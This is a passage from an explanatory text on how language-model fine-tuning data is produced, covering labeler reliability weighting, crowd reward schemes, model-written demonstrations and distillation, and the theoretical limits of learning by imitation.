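$$w=\frac{\beta_i\,p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\beta_i\,p_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-\beta_i)/K}.$$

Suppose a question has four possible labels, and a labeler chooses one to which the model gives a probability of 0.1. The label's weight is 0.78 if the labeler's reliability is 0.9, but only 0.04 if it is 0.1, in which case the label hardly changes the model. A labeler's reliability goes up whenever the model gives their label a probability above $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of possible labels, and down otherwise.

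This method works if good labelers tend to agree and bad ones make scattered mistakes. It cannot distinguish a careless labeler from a careful one with an unusual opinion, so Ghiasvand and colleagues use it for questions with a reference answer and leave differences of opinion to other methods.

Tests of the REALM training method used real labels from crowd workers, which varied widely in quality. In a set of Wikipedia comments, individual workers agreed with the reference labels between 9 and 100 percent of the time on whether a comment was a personal attack. A 250-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way on one label per comment reached 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 92.4 percent with REALM and 96.3 percent when trained on the reference labels. Across three such datasets, REALM outperformed the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points. Taking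 a majority vote among labelers sometimes did worse than training on every label, because unreliable labelers could outvote the rest.

A developer who screens applicants should expect a smaller benefit from REALM. For the Wikipedia comments, Ghiasvand and colleagues trained on labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least, so the workers differed in quality more than usual. On a fourth dataset, labeled by 82 trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

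The largest gain, 50 points, came from a simulation with two-choice questions. Two of the three simulated labelers were right only 10 percent of the time, far worse than guessing, so ordinary fine-tuning mostly taught the model wrong answers.

REALM cannot yet handle demonstrations. Labelers don't pick written answers from a short list, so there is no obvious way to describe what a labeler guessing at random would write. Ghiasvand and colleagues used models of at most 780 million parameters, and larger models may be better at ignoring bad labels without help.

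### Rewarding groups of contributors

*Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Valapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes opening the work to a large crowd and paying people by results. In each round, the developer divides contributors into groups and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each group's examples. The copy closest to a target set by an expert becomes the starting point for the next round. With three groups, members of the best group get three points each, members of the second get two each, and members of the last get one each.

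In a first experiment, the researchers tried to make a model's Reddit comments express a chosen emotion. They trained either one model on 100 comments or three competing copies per round for three rounds. A classifier scored the results on 28 emotions, and the researchers measured how far the scores were from the target. Competition reduced the distance by 55 percent for neutral comments, 20 percent for disappointment and 5 percent for nervousness. Some of this may be luck, since they picked each winner by the same distance they reported.

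A second experiment tested whether the points were fair, using the Shapley value as the standard. A person's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that person joins the group, taken over every possible joining order. If one writer alone would improve a model by 6, another alone by 2 and both together by 10, the first writer adds 6 when joining first and 8 when joining second, for a Shapley value of 7. The second writer's is 3. The points system would give them equal points when they are in the same group. It can distinguish their contributions only over many rounds, as they are placed in different groups.

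Sotiropoulos and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of this with 10 to 100 users. They represented the model as a position in a space of film genres instead of training a language model, and used people's recorded film preferences in place of their contributions. The points tracked the Shapley values more closely when the groups were random, and less closely as the number of users grew.

Both experiments used data in place of human contributors, so nobody could slack off, cheat or paste in a chatbot's answer. The results therefore offer some evidence about whether the points measure contributions, but they don't show whether the points would make anyone write more carefully. The scheme might even encourage idleness, since a lazy member of a winning group earns as much as a diligent one. Sotiropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed honest participation and that a trial with real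 people has to come next.

### From writing answers to setting standards

Meta moved its labelers from writing answers to comparing them after Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2's answers were often as good as the labelers' own. One plausible explanation is that the model learned from many writers. The model assigns little probability to mistakes that only one writer makes, such as a clumsy sentence or a factual error, so its typical answer can be better than the typical labeler's. If so, paying for more answers of the same quality would add little.

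PLLuM collected over 40,000 annotated items for its later training on preferences. For some of these, annotators ranked four answers to a prompt, and if none was good enough, they wrote one themselves.

As models improved, developers also needed people with knowledge the models lacked, since a linguistics graduate can judge an email but not a diagnosis. By 2025, companies such as Surge AI and Mercor were recruiting doctors, lawyers and programmers, and much of the experts' work was setting standards for answers rather than writing them. For example, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of answers to health questions. Each rubric lists what a good answer to a particular conversation should include or avoid, with points for each item, and a language model uses it to grade answers.

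Experts use their time better when they write rubrics instead of demonstrations, because a demonstration shows the model only one acceptable wording, while a rubric can be used to check any answer to the same question. For example, a doctor might write that an answer about chest pain should tell the user to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm. A developer can use such checks as rewards in reinforcement learning. But the doctor still has to guess what the person with chest pain already knows and how much explanation they want.

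## Demonstrations written by models

Experts have moved on to writing rubrics, and models now write most demonstrations. The model that writes the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. When the teacher is stronger than the student, researchers call this distillation.

### Inventing tasks from a few examples

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data. They and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and a sample answer. A program then repeated four steps.

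1. It showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six by people and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.

2. GPT-3 labeled each new instruction as a classification task or something else.

3. GPT-3 wrote an input, if the task needed one, and then an answer. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to match. Otherwise its inputs were lopsided: for a task about spotting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences.

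4. The program discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones or mentioned things a language model can't handle, such as pictures.

The first step makes use of the habit that had made GPT-3 a poor assistant, which was to answer a request with more requests.

The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92 percent of the instructions made sense but only 58 percent of the answers were acceptable. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, fine-tuned by OpenAI on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Because so many of the answers in the data were wrong, GPT-3 probably learned mostly what an answer looks like and when to stop. Kopiczko and colleagues' success with wrong mathematical solutions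 suggests the same.

Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 instructions based on everyday uses such as email, and had the writer of each instruction judge the answers. Unlike OpenAI's labelers, these judges knew what the prompt meant, but they had a stake in the method. The self-trained GPT-3 gave acceptable answers about 5 percentage points less often than the early InstructGPT model. When the team had DaVinci003, a later OpenAI model, rewrite all the training answers, the GPT-3 model trained on them improved by a further 10 percent.

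A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used DaVinci003 to write both the instructions and the responses for *Alpaca*. They started from the same 175 tasks and generated 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison judged by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and DaVinci003 won 89 times. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the test was limited. They also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than DaVinci003 did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

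### Other ways to get answers from models

A developer can have a teacher model answer real users' prompts instead of invented ones. For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took 100,000 prompts from WildChat conversations between users and GPT-4. They found that such prompts were important for general chat, but that prompts aimed at a particular skill improved that skill more.

For those skills, Lambert and colleagues still had models write the prompts. A model that writes thousands of problems tends to repeat itself, so they gave it a different persona each time, drawn from a collection of about 250,000. For example, the persona of a baker should lead to different arithmetic problems than that of a machine learning researcher. GPT-4o wrote about 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions this way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs for 35,000 coding problems.

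In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write the prompts instead of the answers. For each piece of human-written text from the web, the model wrote a prompt that the text could answer. The same model then picked the best pairs for training. The people who wrote the answers were writing for readers of a web page and never saw the prompts.

A developer can also fine-tune a model on its own answers, sampling several for each prompt and keeping those that pass a check. A program can check mathematics by comparing the final result with a known one, but another model usually has to grade a poem or an email. *Grove MoE* (2025) describes a version that uses answers from several other companies' models. Its developers began with one to two million examples from annotators and open datasets, generated new prompts, and sampled answers from those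 models. They filtered the code, mathematics and logic with rules, then had a model check everything against a detailed rubric.

In another method, the developer puts a list of principles, such as "say so if you are unsure", before each prompt and collects the model's answers. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the prompts and answers without the principles, much as in Anthropic's context distillation. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) combines this method with a version of Self-Instruct in which the model lists topics and then writes prompts about them, including adversarial prompts.

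### Why a model can learn more from another model

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) found that model-written answers were often better training data for reasoning tasks than human-written ones, contrary to what one would expect. They trained models on up to 1,000 problems with either the dataset's human solutions or solutions by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the share of problems that Mistral 7B solved.

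| Solutions used for training | Grade-school problems, after training on them | Algebra, after training on it | Grade-school problems, after training on algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 18.5% | 41.3% |
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 30.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6% | 27.7% | 55.4% |

Training on the human solutions barely helped on the task they came from. The last column shows that a model trained on human-written algebra solutions got much worse at easier problems it could already solve.

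GPT-4's solutions are longer than the human ones, so the extra detail might explain the difference. But when Mistral was trained on even more detailed algebra solutions from GPT-4, its score fell from 30.2 to 23.9 percent. Ren and colleagues propose that familiarity also matters. Before fine-tuning, Mistral and Llama 2 gave model-written solutions a much lower perplexity than human ones, meaning the wording was more predictable to them.

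To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 write a solution and then paraphrase it, and sorted the versions by their perplexity for the student. Mistral scored 30.3 percent after training on the low-perplexity algebra solutions (2.10) and 23.1 percent after training on the high-perplexity ones (4.66). The effect was smaller on other tasks and nearly vanished for Llama 2 on common-sense questions. The lower scores may also reflect worse solutions rather than higher perplexity. In the same experiment with Claude, the low-perplexity sets produced exactly the same scores as Claude's direct answers, so they were probably the originals. The high-perplexity sets would then be paraphrases, which may be clumsier or contain new mistakes.

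In a more convincing experiment, Mistral answered each problem itself, and GPT-4 corrected only the errors. The corrected answers were shorter and less polished than GPT-4's own, but training on them worked about as well. Mistral reached 31.4 percent on algebra and 56.2 percent on the grade-school problems.

Training on a model's own correct answers, without any corrections, gave mixed results. Mistral improved to 25.7 percent on algebra, but on multiple-choice common-sense questions it scored 58.6 percent, compared with 68.0 percent after training on human explanations. The researchers read the selected answers and found that many had reached the right choice through bad reasoning, which the filter missed because it checked only the choice.

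Both students had already been through their developers' instruction training, so they tended to write in an assistant's style. A base model without that training might assign human writing a higher probability. Familiar answers may also teach a model less that is new, as the short solutions did in Kang and colleagues' experiments. For instance, a labeler may have noticed something about users that the model hasn't learned. An answer that reflects it would be improbable to the model for that reason, and a developer who selects for familiarity would discard it.

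### Model judges and human answers

Filters that use a model as the judge may also remove human answers. In *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four models compared human answers directly with answers by other models, and all four strongly preferred the model-written ones. The human answers came from No Robots and from experts hired for the project.

The human answers were still useful to the same judges. In the main experiment, people and models compared pairs of model-written answers to 438 prompts. Each pair had four human judgments, and the people never saw the human-written answer. Showing that answer to the model judges as a reference raised their agreement with people from 59.4 to 62.6 percent for GPT-4 and from 66.2 to 67.9 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, but lowered it from 58.7 to 56.8 percent for the smallest judge. People agreed with one another 67.0 percent of the time. References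 written by GPT-4 Turbo helped less than human ones.

The benefit of the human reference depended on the task. It raised Llama 70B's agreement with people from 64.8 to 73.0 percent on questions about a supplied text, but lowered it from 65.3 to 62.5 percent on brainstorming, where a list of ideas can be good without resembling the reference.

Lyu and colleagues suspect that the judges favor the style of model-written text and overlook other qualities, including correctness. They did not have people compare the human and model answers, so the judges may sometimes have been right, as Meta's experience with Llama 2 suggests. But a judge that prefers one kind of writer so consistently is a poor tool for deciding whether to pay for human demonstrations.

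### The false promise

By early 2023 many people believed that anyone could copy ChatGPT by training a free model on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their main dataset contained about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord, a chat service. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

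In the first evaluation, crowd workers judged about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers to 255 prompts to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests with definite answers, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models. Training on more data did not improve their results, but starting from a larger base model did.

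Gudibande and colleagues found that the students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model did so 13 percent of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT contained a list 83 percent of the time. Asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, a student produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but almost everything it wrote was wrong. Crowd workers who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors, and the researchers had already removed programming prompts because the workers could not judge them. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge.

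Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers of a few words. After training on these, the 13-billion-parameter model's score on a test of similar questions rose from 20 to 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Training on the broad collection of conversations instead lowered the score to 15. Format may explain part of the drop, because the test counted only answers that matched the expected words, and a model trained on chatty replies is less likely to match them. But format can't explain the lack of progress on the other tests.

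### Distillation since 2023

The study concluded that students fall short when their base model is much weaker than the teacher's. It predicted that a developer with an equally good base model could copy an assistant's behavior easily, and a later experiment fits this prediction. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers prompted a finished open model until it produced about 930,000 examples resembling its original fine-tuning data. They then trained OLMo 2 7B, a base model, once on the original data and once on the extracted data. The two versions scored about the same on every benchmark except one for following instructions, although the extracted set had a third fewer tokens.

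Better base models and more targeted data have also made distillation from stronger teachers more successful. Tülu 3 70B averaged 72.6 on a set of tests after supervised fine-tuning alone, using mostly model-generated data. This was close to the 74.1 of Meta's own assistant built on the same base model. Lambert and colleagues chose the data to improve the skills those tests measure, so this is closer to large-scale narrow imitation than to the broad copying that failed in 2023. Teachers now also supply long reasoning, as they did in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments.

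### How much people still write

Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning set has 939,344 prompts. About 1.8 percent come from two sources with answers that people wrote as demonstrations, No Robots (9,500) and Open Assistant (7,132). The human share could be higher under a broader definition of human writing. FLAN supplies another 89,982 examples adapted from older research datasets, and Aya, a multilingual collection, supplies 100,000. If people wrote all of those answers too, the share would be 22 percent. But many of FLAN's answers are short labels, which have little in common with the explanations labelers write as demonstrations.

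Open Assistant's share is even smaller in Olmo 3's data, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists and reuses. Open Assistant again contributes 7,132 examples, or 0.3 percent of about 2.1 million. WildChat contributes 302,406, more than forty times as many.

Model-written demonstrations also reach Olmo 3 before supervised fine-tuning begins. Its developers included Tülu 3's fine-tuning data in midtraining, a late phase of building the base model, where it made up 1.1 percent of 100 billion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025). This exposes the base model to many assistant answers, so those used later in fine-tuning should already be familiar to it.

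People still write demonstrations when no model can write good ones, as the PLLuM project did for Polish. The companies with the most widely used assistants publish too little for anyone to calculate what share of their demonstrations people wrote.

### Whose idea of a good answer

Demonstrations written by a model still contain a guess about what the user wants. Suppose the woman who worried about sounding rude had sent her email to GPT-4 through WildChat, and GPT-4 had shortened it. A student model trained on that exchange would learn to shorten emails too. That interpretation of her request would come from GPT-4, and so from the people and methods that trained it.

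Student models inherit their teacher's habits even when nobody intends it. Alpaca's answers were short because DaVinci003's were. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic and declined questionable requests much as ChatGPT did. They count this as an advantage because it saves the cost of collecting such examples, but it also spreads OpenAI's decisions about what to refuse to models that other groups built. The Tülu 3 team removed examples containing words such as "OpenAI". This kind of filter can remove answers that name the wrong company, but it can't detect a tendency to make every email shorter.

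The filter that selects demonstrations can shape the training set more than the teacher model that writes them. Suppose the teacher shortens one email in ten and softens the rest, and the developer samples eight versions of each email and keeps the one a judge rates highest. If the judge always prefers a short email, the chance that the kept version is short is $1-0.9^8$, or 57 percent. Most of the training set will then be short emails, although only a tenth of the teacher's versions were short. The training set therefore depends heavily on what the people who trained the judge or wrote its rubric thought users want.

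Written principles at least make the decision visible, because anyone can read the list and object to it. But a short list leaves most cases open. "Be helpful" doesn't settle whether the email should be softer or shorter, so the model relies on what it learned from web text and earlier training. A more specific rule, such as "keep the writer's tone unless asked to change it", would settle that question for every user, as PLLuM's guidelines did for product comparisons.

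A model's guess about users may be as good as a labeler's. It was trained on far more emails than any labeler has read, and models were better than people at naming most emotions in strangers' posts. The greater danger is that a single teacher model may misread a request the same way in thousands of examples, whereas forty labelers will misread it in different ways at least some of the time. Using several teachers helps only if they differ, and Ren and colleagues' perplexity results suggest that models write more like one another than like people.

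Real conversations include the user's reaction, which neither a labeler nor a teacher model can supply. If the woman replies "no, I meant less harsh", the developer learns what she wanted. But the usual training loss doesn't treat that reply as a correction. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, trained on all of ChatGPT's turns in a conversation, so a student model would learn to write the abrupt first email as well as the softer second one.

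## What imitation cannot learn about preferences

Training by imitation has weaknesses besides its failure to learn from a user's correction. Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why a model trained this way can fall short of what people want. The loss does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. It also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Finally, the model learns by continuing text that people wrote, but once trained it has to continue its own.

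### Serious and trivial errors

Suppose a labeler writes that a patient has a large bruise and should take 5 mg of a drug. If the model gives "large" and "big" a probability of 0.5 each, its loss on that word is ln 2, or 0.693. If it gives "5" and "50" a probability of 0.5 each, its loss on the dose is the same. The choice of adjective makes no difference to the patient, but half the model's answers would recommend a tenfold overdose.

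With enough data and a capable enough model, training would still get the dose right, because if every labeler writes 5 mg, the loss is lowest when the model gives 5 mg a probability of 1. All real models fall short of this, and the loss can then favor the wrong one. One model might give the labeler's adjective a probability of 0.9 and the correct dose 0.5, while another gives the adjective 0.5 and the dose 0.8. Their losses on the two words are 0.80 and 0.92, so a developer who went by the loss would choose the model that gets the dose wrong half the time.

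Part of the problem is that the loss depends only on the probability of the labeler's exact text. For problems with a checkable answer, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the total probability of all texts that lead to the right result. Suppose a model gives "Take 5 mg" a probability of 0.3, "The dose is 5 mg" 0.3 and "Take 50 mg" 0.4. If the labeler wrote "Take 5 mg", the usual loss is 1.20. Moving 0.2 of the probability from "The dose is 5 mg" to "Take 5 mg" cuts the loss to 0.69, but 40 percent of the answers are still overdoses. The total probability of a correct dose stays at 0.6, so a loss based on that total would not improve.

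To use that likelihood, a developer needs a program that recognizes a correct dose however it is worded, and a demonstration doesn't come with one. The method also treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, so 6 mg would count the same as 50 mg.

The same paper compares maximum likelihood with ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average success rate, while maximum likelihood maximizes the average of its logarithm. Going from 1 to 2 percent on one problem adds as much to the average success rate as going from 50 to 51 percent on another. But the first improvement raises the logarithm by 0.69, and the second by only 0.02. Maximum likelihood therefore puts most weight on right answers that the model almost never gives. In supervised fine-tuning, the "right answer" is whatever the labeler wrote, so training heavily penalizes the model for giving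 any demonstration a very low probability, whether the demonstration is good or bad.

### Good and poor demonstrations

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. Seventy percent of labelers write "Use a stain remover", which users value at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 30 percent explain what to do step by step, and users value their answer at 0.9. A model that imitates the labelers perfectly will give each answer as often as they do, for an average value of

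$$0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.9=0.55.$$

A model that always gave the steps would average 0.9.

To see why training leads to 0.55, let $q(y)$ be the share of labelers who write answer $y$ and $p(y)$ the probability that the model gives it. The average loss per demonstration is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\ln p(y)=-\sum_y q(y)\ln q(y)+\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the labelers. The second is the forward KL divergence from the labelers to the model, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the labelers' proportions exactly.

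| Probability that the model gives the steps | Average loss | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 3.23 | 0.895 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.90 |

In this example, users get better answers as the loss gets worse. A model that never produced "Use a stain remover" would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to an answer that labelers wrote.

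The KL penalty in reinforcement learning reverses the roles of the two distributions. It averages over the model's answers instead of the labelers', so the divergence stays finite when the model drops an answer. It would be 1.20 if the model always gave the steps and 0.36 if it always recommended a stain remover. The model can therefore specialize, but the penalty is smaller if it specializes in the majority's answer. Neither version of the divergence includes the numbers 0.4 and 0.9.

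Real datasets often contain demonstrations of uneven quality. When labelers rated Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues, they gave the human-written ones a perfect score only 23 percent of the time. For CNN/DM, a popular dataset of news articles with summaries, labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the summary supplied with it. The researchers checked this themselves and generally agreed with the labelers.

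### Continuing from a mistake

When a model answers a user, it continues from its own earlier tokens instead of a labeler's. Suppose it begins "There are three ways to remove the stain" but has learned only two. Labelers who wrote that sentence had a third way in mind, so none of the demonstrations show how to recover from this mistake.

If every token has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer is free of errors with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 percent. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suspected that this is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction.

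Ross and Bagnell had analyzed the problem for behavior cloning in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate their result and then reply to it. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each worth up to one point, and the imitator has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step while it is still on the demonstrator's path. In the worst case, a mistake at step $h$ loses the points for that step and all later ones. The expected loss of points is then at most

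$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-h+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 2 points for a 200-step task and about 200 points for a 2,000-step task, a hundredfold increase for a task ten times longer. Errors do this much damage in some tasks. A self-driving car that drifts off the road may encounter nothing that resembles its training data and never get back. Errors in text often do less damage, because a poor choice of word rarely spoils the rest of an answer.

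Foster and colleagues showed that the number of demonstrations a model needs doesn't have to grow this way. Their argument relies on the logarithmic loss that language models use. The losses on an answer's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, so training fits whole answers as well as single steps. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

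$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$J(\pi^*)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the average rewards of the demonstrator and the imitator, $R$ is the most reward a single answer can earn, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the model could represent. The answer length $H$ does not appear. If users give each answer one score between 0 and 1, then $R=1$ and long answers need no more demonstrations than short ones. If every token can earn a point, then $R=H$, and the gap grows in proportion to the length rather than to its square.

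This result casts doubt on the 13 percent calculation, which holds the error rate per token fixed regardless of answer length. Longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from. If a given number of demonstrations reduces the chance that an answer departs from the demonstrator at any point to 10 percent, the error rate per token is about 0.05 percent for 200-token answers and 0.005 percent for 2,000-token answers.

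Language models meet only some of the proof's conditions. A model has to use the same parameters at every position, as language models do, because otherwise $|\Pi|$ grows with the length. The demonstrator also has to be consistent, but forty labelers will write different answers to the same prompt. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker bound, in which halving the gap can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. This bound still does not depend on length if the whole answer gets a single score, but the quadratic growth can return if each token is scored.

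The most doubtful condition is that the model can represent the demonstrator's behavior exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the imitator the same design as the neural network it copied. Longer runs did not make imitation harder for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but they did for a language task in which the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex expert.

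Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when the model cannot match the demonstrator. This can happen because the model is too small, because it is learning from a stronger teacher, or because the demonstrator knew something the model can't see, such as a web page the labeler had open. They measured the difference between two models' whole answers by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical models. In some cases, the best available model is at a distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, but training with the usual loss picks one whose distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, where $H$ is the length of the answer, so errors do build up with length.

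They also proved that no loss that adds up a score for each token can avoid a factor of this size. A method that avoids it exists in theory but takes far too much computation. They showed, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length for a simplified class of language models.

Another remedy is to collect different data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert says what to do in each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those corrections. Its guarantees therefore apply to the situations the learner itself reaches. Some of PLLuM's annotators did something similar when they talked to an early model and corrected its replies.

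Foster and colleagues found that, under the favorable conditions of their proof, such corrections don't generally reduce the effect of length. But they also constructed a two-step task where corrections do help, because the expert's first move is very hard to copy but any wrong first move is easy to fix. A learner that gets corrections can ignore the first move and learn the second, whereas one that only watches the expert needs a great many demonstrations. Similarly, an assistant may not need to master every labeler's way of opening an answer if it can get to the point from any opening.

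### Whether a model can surpass the people it imitates

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model trained by imitation can at best equal the people it imitates. It studies when a model does better than the best single expert in its training data.

A version of this claim has been proved. Suppose each prompt is equally likely to go to any of the experts, and the model learns their combined distribution perfectly. Its average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. In the wine-stain example, labelers who recommend a stain remover get a reward of 0.4, those who give the steps get 0.9, and the model averages 0.55.

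The result changes if the developer lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors the most probable tokens. In the usual method, the model raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose every labeler answers a factual question correctly 60 percent of the time and otherwise gives one of four wrong answers, each 10 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model is also right 60 percent of the time. This rises to 90 percent at 0.5 and 99.7 percent at 0.25. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as an implicit majority vote among the experts.

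They tested this with chess, training models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games people had played on the website Lichess. The models were given no board or rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player whose games they were trained on.

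Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then make one terrible move, but different players make different terrible moves, so no single bad move wins the vote.

The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because its training games were less varied, and they confirmed the lower variety for common positions. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. Stronger players know things that the 1500 players don't, and a vote among the 1500 players cannot supply that knowledge. They say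 their results are about removing errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

Imitation can therefore outperform its demonstrators when their mistakes are scattered, but not when most of them make the same mistake. In the wine-stain example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of stain-remover answers from 70 to 84 percent and reduces the average value from 0.55 to 0.48. Near zero, the model always recommends a stain remover, which users like less, and the value falls to 0.4. If most labelers misread a request in the same way, as they might with the woman's email, a low temperature will make the misreading more consistent.

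A model can also do better than any one expert by learning from each on their own subject. Suppose doctors write all the medical answers and lawyers write all the legal ones. A model that imitates both groups well will beat every doctor on law and every lawyer on medicine, even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that every expert is equally likely to answer every prompt, and they note that dropping this assumption might change the result. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways of surpassing the sources of the data: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. In experiments with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped.

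The evidence from summarization is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues report that on CNN/DM, a model trained only to imitate wrote better summaries than those in the dataset when sampled at a low temperature. But the dataset's summaries were a weak standard, and the model copied much of its text from the articles. On Reddit posts, they sampled at temperature 0, which they had found worked best, and the 6.7-billion-parameter imitator got a perfect score 20 percent of the time, slightly less often than the people it had learned from. After reinforcement learning on comparisons, a model of the same size got one 45 percent of the time.

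### What a demonstration leaves out

Better sampling cannot recover information that the labeler never gave. A demonstration contains the answer the labeler wrote, but not the answers they rejected or how much worse those were. Suppose three labelers would score three ways of handling the woman's email as follows.

| Response | Labeler A | Labeler B | Labeler C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soften it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
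| Shorten it | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave it unchanged | 0 | 0 | 9 |

All three labelers soften the email, so their demonstrations are identical. Suppose another user sends the same draft and asks the assistant not to add or replace any words, which rules out most ways of softening it. Labeler A would want the assistant to shorten the email, and labeler C would want it left unchanged. A model trained on their demonstrations cannot learn that they disagree.

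Several demonstrations for each prompt would help. If labelers choose better answers more often, the frequencies carry information about how good the answers are. A standard assumption is that a labeler writes answer $y$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the value of the answer and $\beta$ measures how erratic the labeler's choices are. If 70 percent write one answer and 30 percent write another, then

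$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)=\beta\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx0.85\,\beta.$$

The developer doesn't know $\beta$, so the same 70–30 split could come from careful labelers who see almost no difference between the answers or careless labelers who see a large one. The size of the difference matters when improving an answer has a drawback, such as a longer wait or a clarifying question.

Even the ranking can be wrong, because labelers also care about their own time. A labeler may value the step-by-step answer about the wine stain at 9 and "Use a stain remover" at 4, but subtract 6 for the extra effort of writing the steps. That leaves the step-by-step answer at 3, so the labeler writes the short one. Another labeler may write the same short answer because they prefer short answers. Most of InstructGPT's demonstrations were short, and a developer cannot tell from the data how often that was because labelers thought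 users wanted short answers.

### Recovering a reward from demonstrations

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning think demonstrations can reveal a good deal about preferences. Their methods look for a reward that would explain observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a given reward. For example, if someone always walks around a lawn instead of across it, an observer might infer that they don't want to step on the grass.

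Many rewards can explain the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything explains any behavior, since every choice is then equally good. Maximum-entropy methods narrow the set of possible rewards by assuming that the demonstrator's choices follow the exponential rule above, usually with $\beta$ fixed at 1.

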